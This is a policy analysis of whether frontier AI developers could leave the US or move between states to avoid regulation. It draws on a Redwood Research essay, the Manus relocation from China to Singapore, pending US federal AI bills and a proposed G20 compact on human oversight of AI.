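Moving abroad would be much harder than moving to Texas. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a leading developer from leaving and probably would. The essay considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether and so must move its chips, employees, money and models.

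The president could first stop an AI company from moving its chips abroad. A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them, and the president can tighten export controls without Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks this could cover bank transfers and model weights. Executives who violated the export controls or this act could go to prison.

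The company could not leave secretly either. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a leading developer would need millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan.

An AI company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could press chip makers not to supply the company, because they depend on American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would also have to refuse the company. Employees could take their savings and what they remembered, but Redwood Research doubts this would be enough to compete.

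The essay concludes that developers will no longer be able to bargain by threatening to relocate. It adds that a president could block a departure more easily than nationalise a company, since nationalisation would need the consent of Congress.

The argument about chips is the strongest part. The United States used the same power in November 2026, when it threatened foreign data centres that served Chinese customers without a licence.

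The emergency law is a less certain tool. It requires a threat from abroad, and a San Francisco company's wish to leave the country fits that condition poorly, though courts have read it loosely. The law also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer might argue that weights are information too, and the government could try to block that argument by placing the weights under export controls. The Supreme Court has ruled against Trump's tariffs, which relied on the same law, but Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes while a ban on moving assets is not.

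Even if every step of its argument is right, the essay covers only a whole company trying to leave. A San Francisco developer could instead keep its staff at home and train one model in Norway, in a data centre owned by its American cloud provider, where the chips are already installed. Redwood Research accepts that a company using an American provider remains within the US government's reach, but the developer could still escape a rule that covered only training on American soil.

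The argument also depends on the government wanting to stop the move. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to cause a backlash. But officials may approve each foreign data centre because they see it as a success for American industry, and the chip rule of November 2026 is lenient towards American companies. A company could therefore move much of its computing abroad before anyone described it as leaving.

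Export controls do not apply to goods driven from California to Texas. The essay therefore gives Congress a reason to ignore threats to leave the country, but it does not help a state legislature that fears losing a company to a neighbouring state. The legislature has less to fear if its law applies to companies because they serve the state's residents, as SB 53 probably does.

### Manus moves from China to Singapore

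One AI company did leave a country whose government wanted to keep its technology. Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up, made Manus, an AI agent for work such as research and coding. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, invested in the company in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, took core technical staff with it and laid off most of its other employees in China.

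The move was easier than the one Redwood Research describes because Manus had little equipment to take. It had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and did not own a large training cluster. Its main assets were its software and the people who wrote it.

Manus had good reasons to stop being a Chinese company. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Anthropic does not offer its models in China. These restrictions depend largely on a company's location and ownership, so Manus could hope to escape them by moving its headquarters to Singapore, which also gave it easier access to foreign customers and investors. Nothing suggests that it left China to avoid a safety rule.

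In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to withdraw from it.

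Beijing let the company leave in 2025 and intervened only after an American buyer appeared. It still had some power over the company because the founders were Chinese citizens who travelled home and the technology had been developed in China. A government can apparently pursue a company after it has moved, as long as it can still reach the people who run it.

The order came four months after Meta announced the purchase. Returning shares and money does not undo what engineers have learned from each other.

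The Manus case partly supports Redwood Research's view, since a determined government did act against a company that had left. It also suggests that governments may act late. The US government would probably notice OpenAI leaving sooner than the Chinese government reacted to Manus, because OpenAI is far larger. A small American start-up with a valuable idea and no data centre might leave as easily as Manus did.

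### A common floor

Lawmakers can also reduce the benefit of moving by setting a minimum standard across a wider area. Suppose a California rule that applies only to work done in the state costs a developer $30 million a year, and Texas has no such rule. Moving to Texas then saves $30 million a year. If a federal standard costs $20 million a year to meet wherever the developer works, moving saves only $10 million.

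Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main features |
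|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan | sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

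The MONITOR Act would do the most to prevent companies from choosing states with looser rules before a release, since they would need the same federal approval in Texas as in California. The SAFE AI Act could go further by regulating work inside the laboratory, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would do the least to discourage companies from comparing states, because it sets no binding safety standard for all of them.

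In its 2024 letter, OpenAI asked for federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws". These proposals would create federal rules but still let states set stricter rules of their own. California's SB 53 already makes some allowance for a federal standard. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, and developers can meet its incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as at least equally strict.

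A federal minimum would not stop a developer from training in another country unless it also covered models trained abroad and sold in the United States. An international agreement could narrow that gap. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

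The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could cover most of the world's computing for AI training. Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese developers rented chips, are not members, although Singapore often attends as a guest.

The compact is still a proposal. If governments agree on principles but do not write them into law, a developer's costs in each country and its reasons to move will stay the same. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so British developers may wait some time for binding rules.
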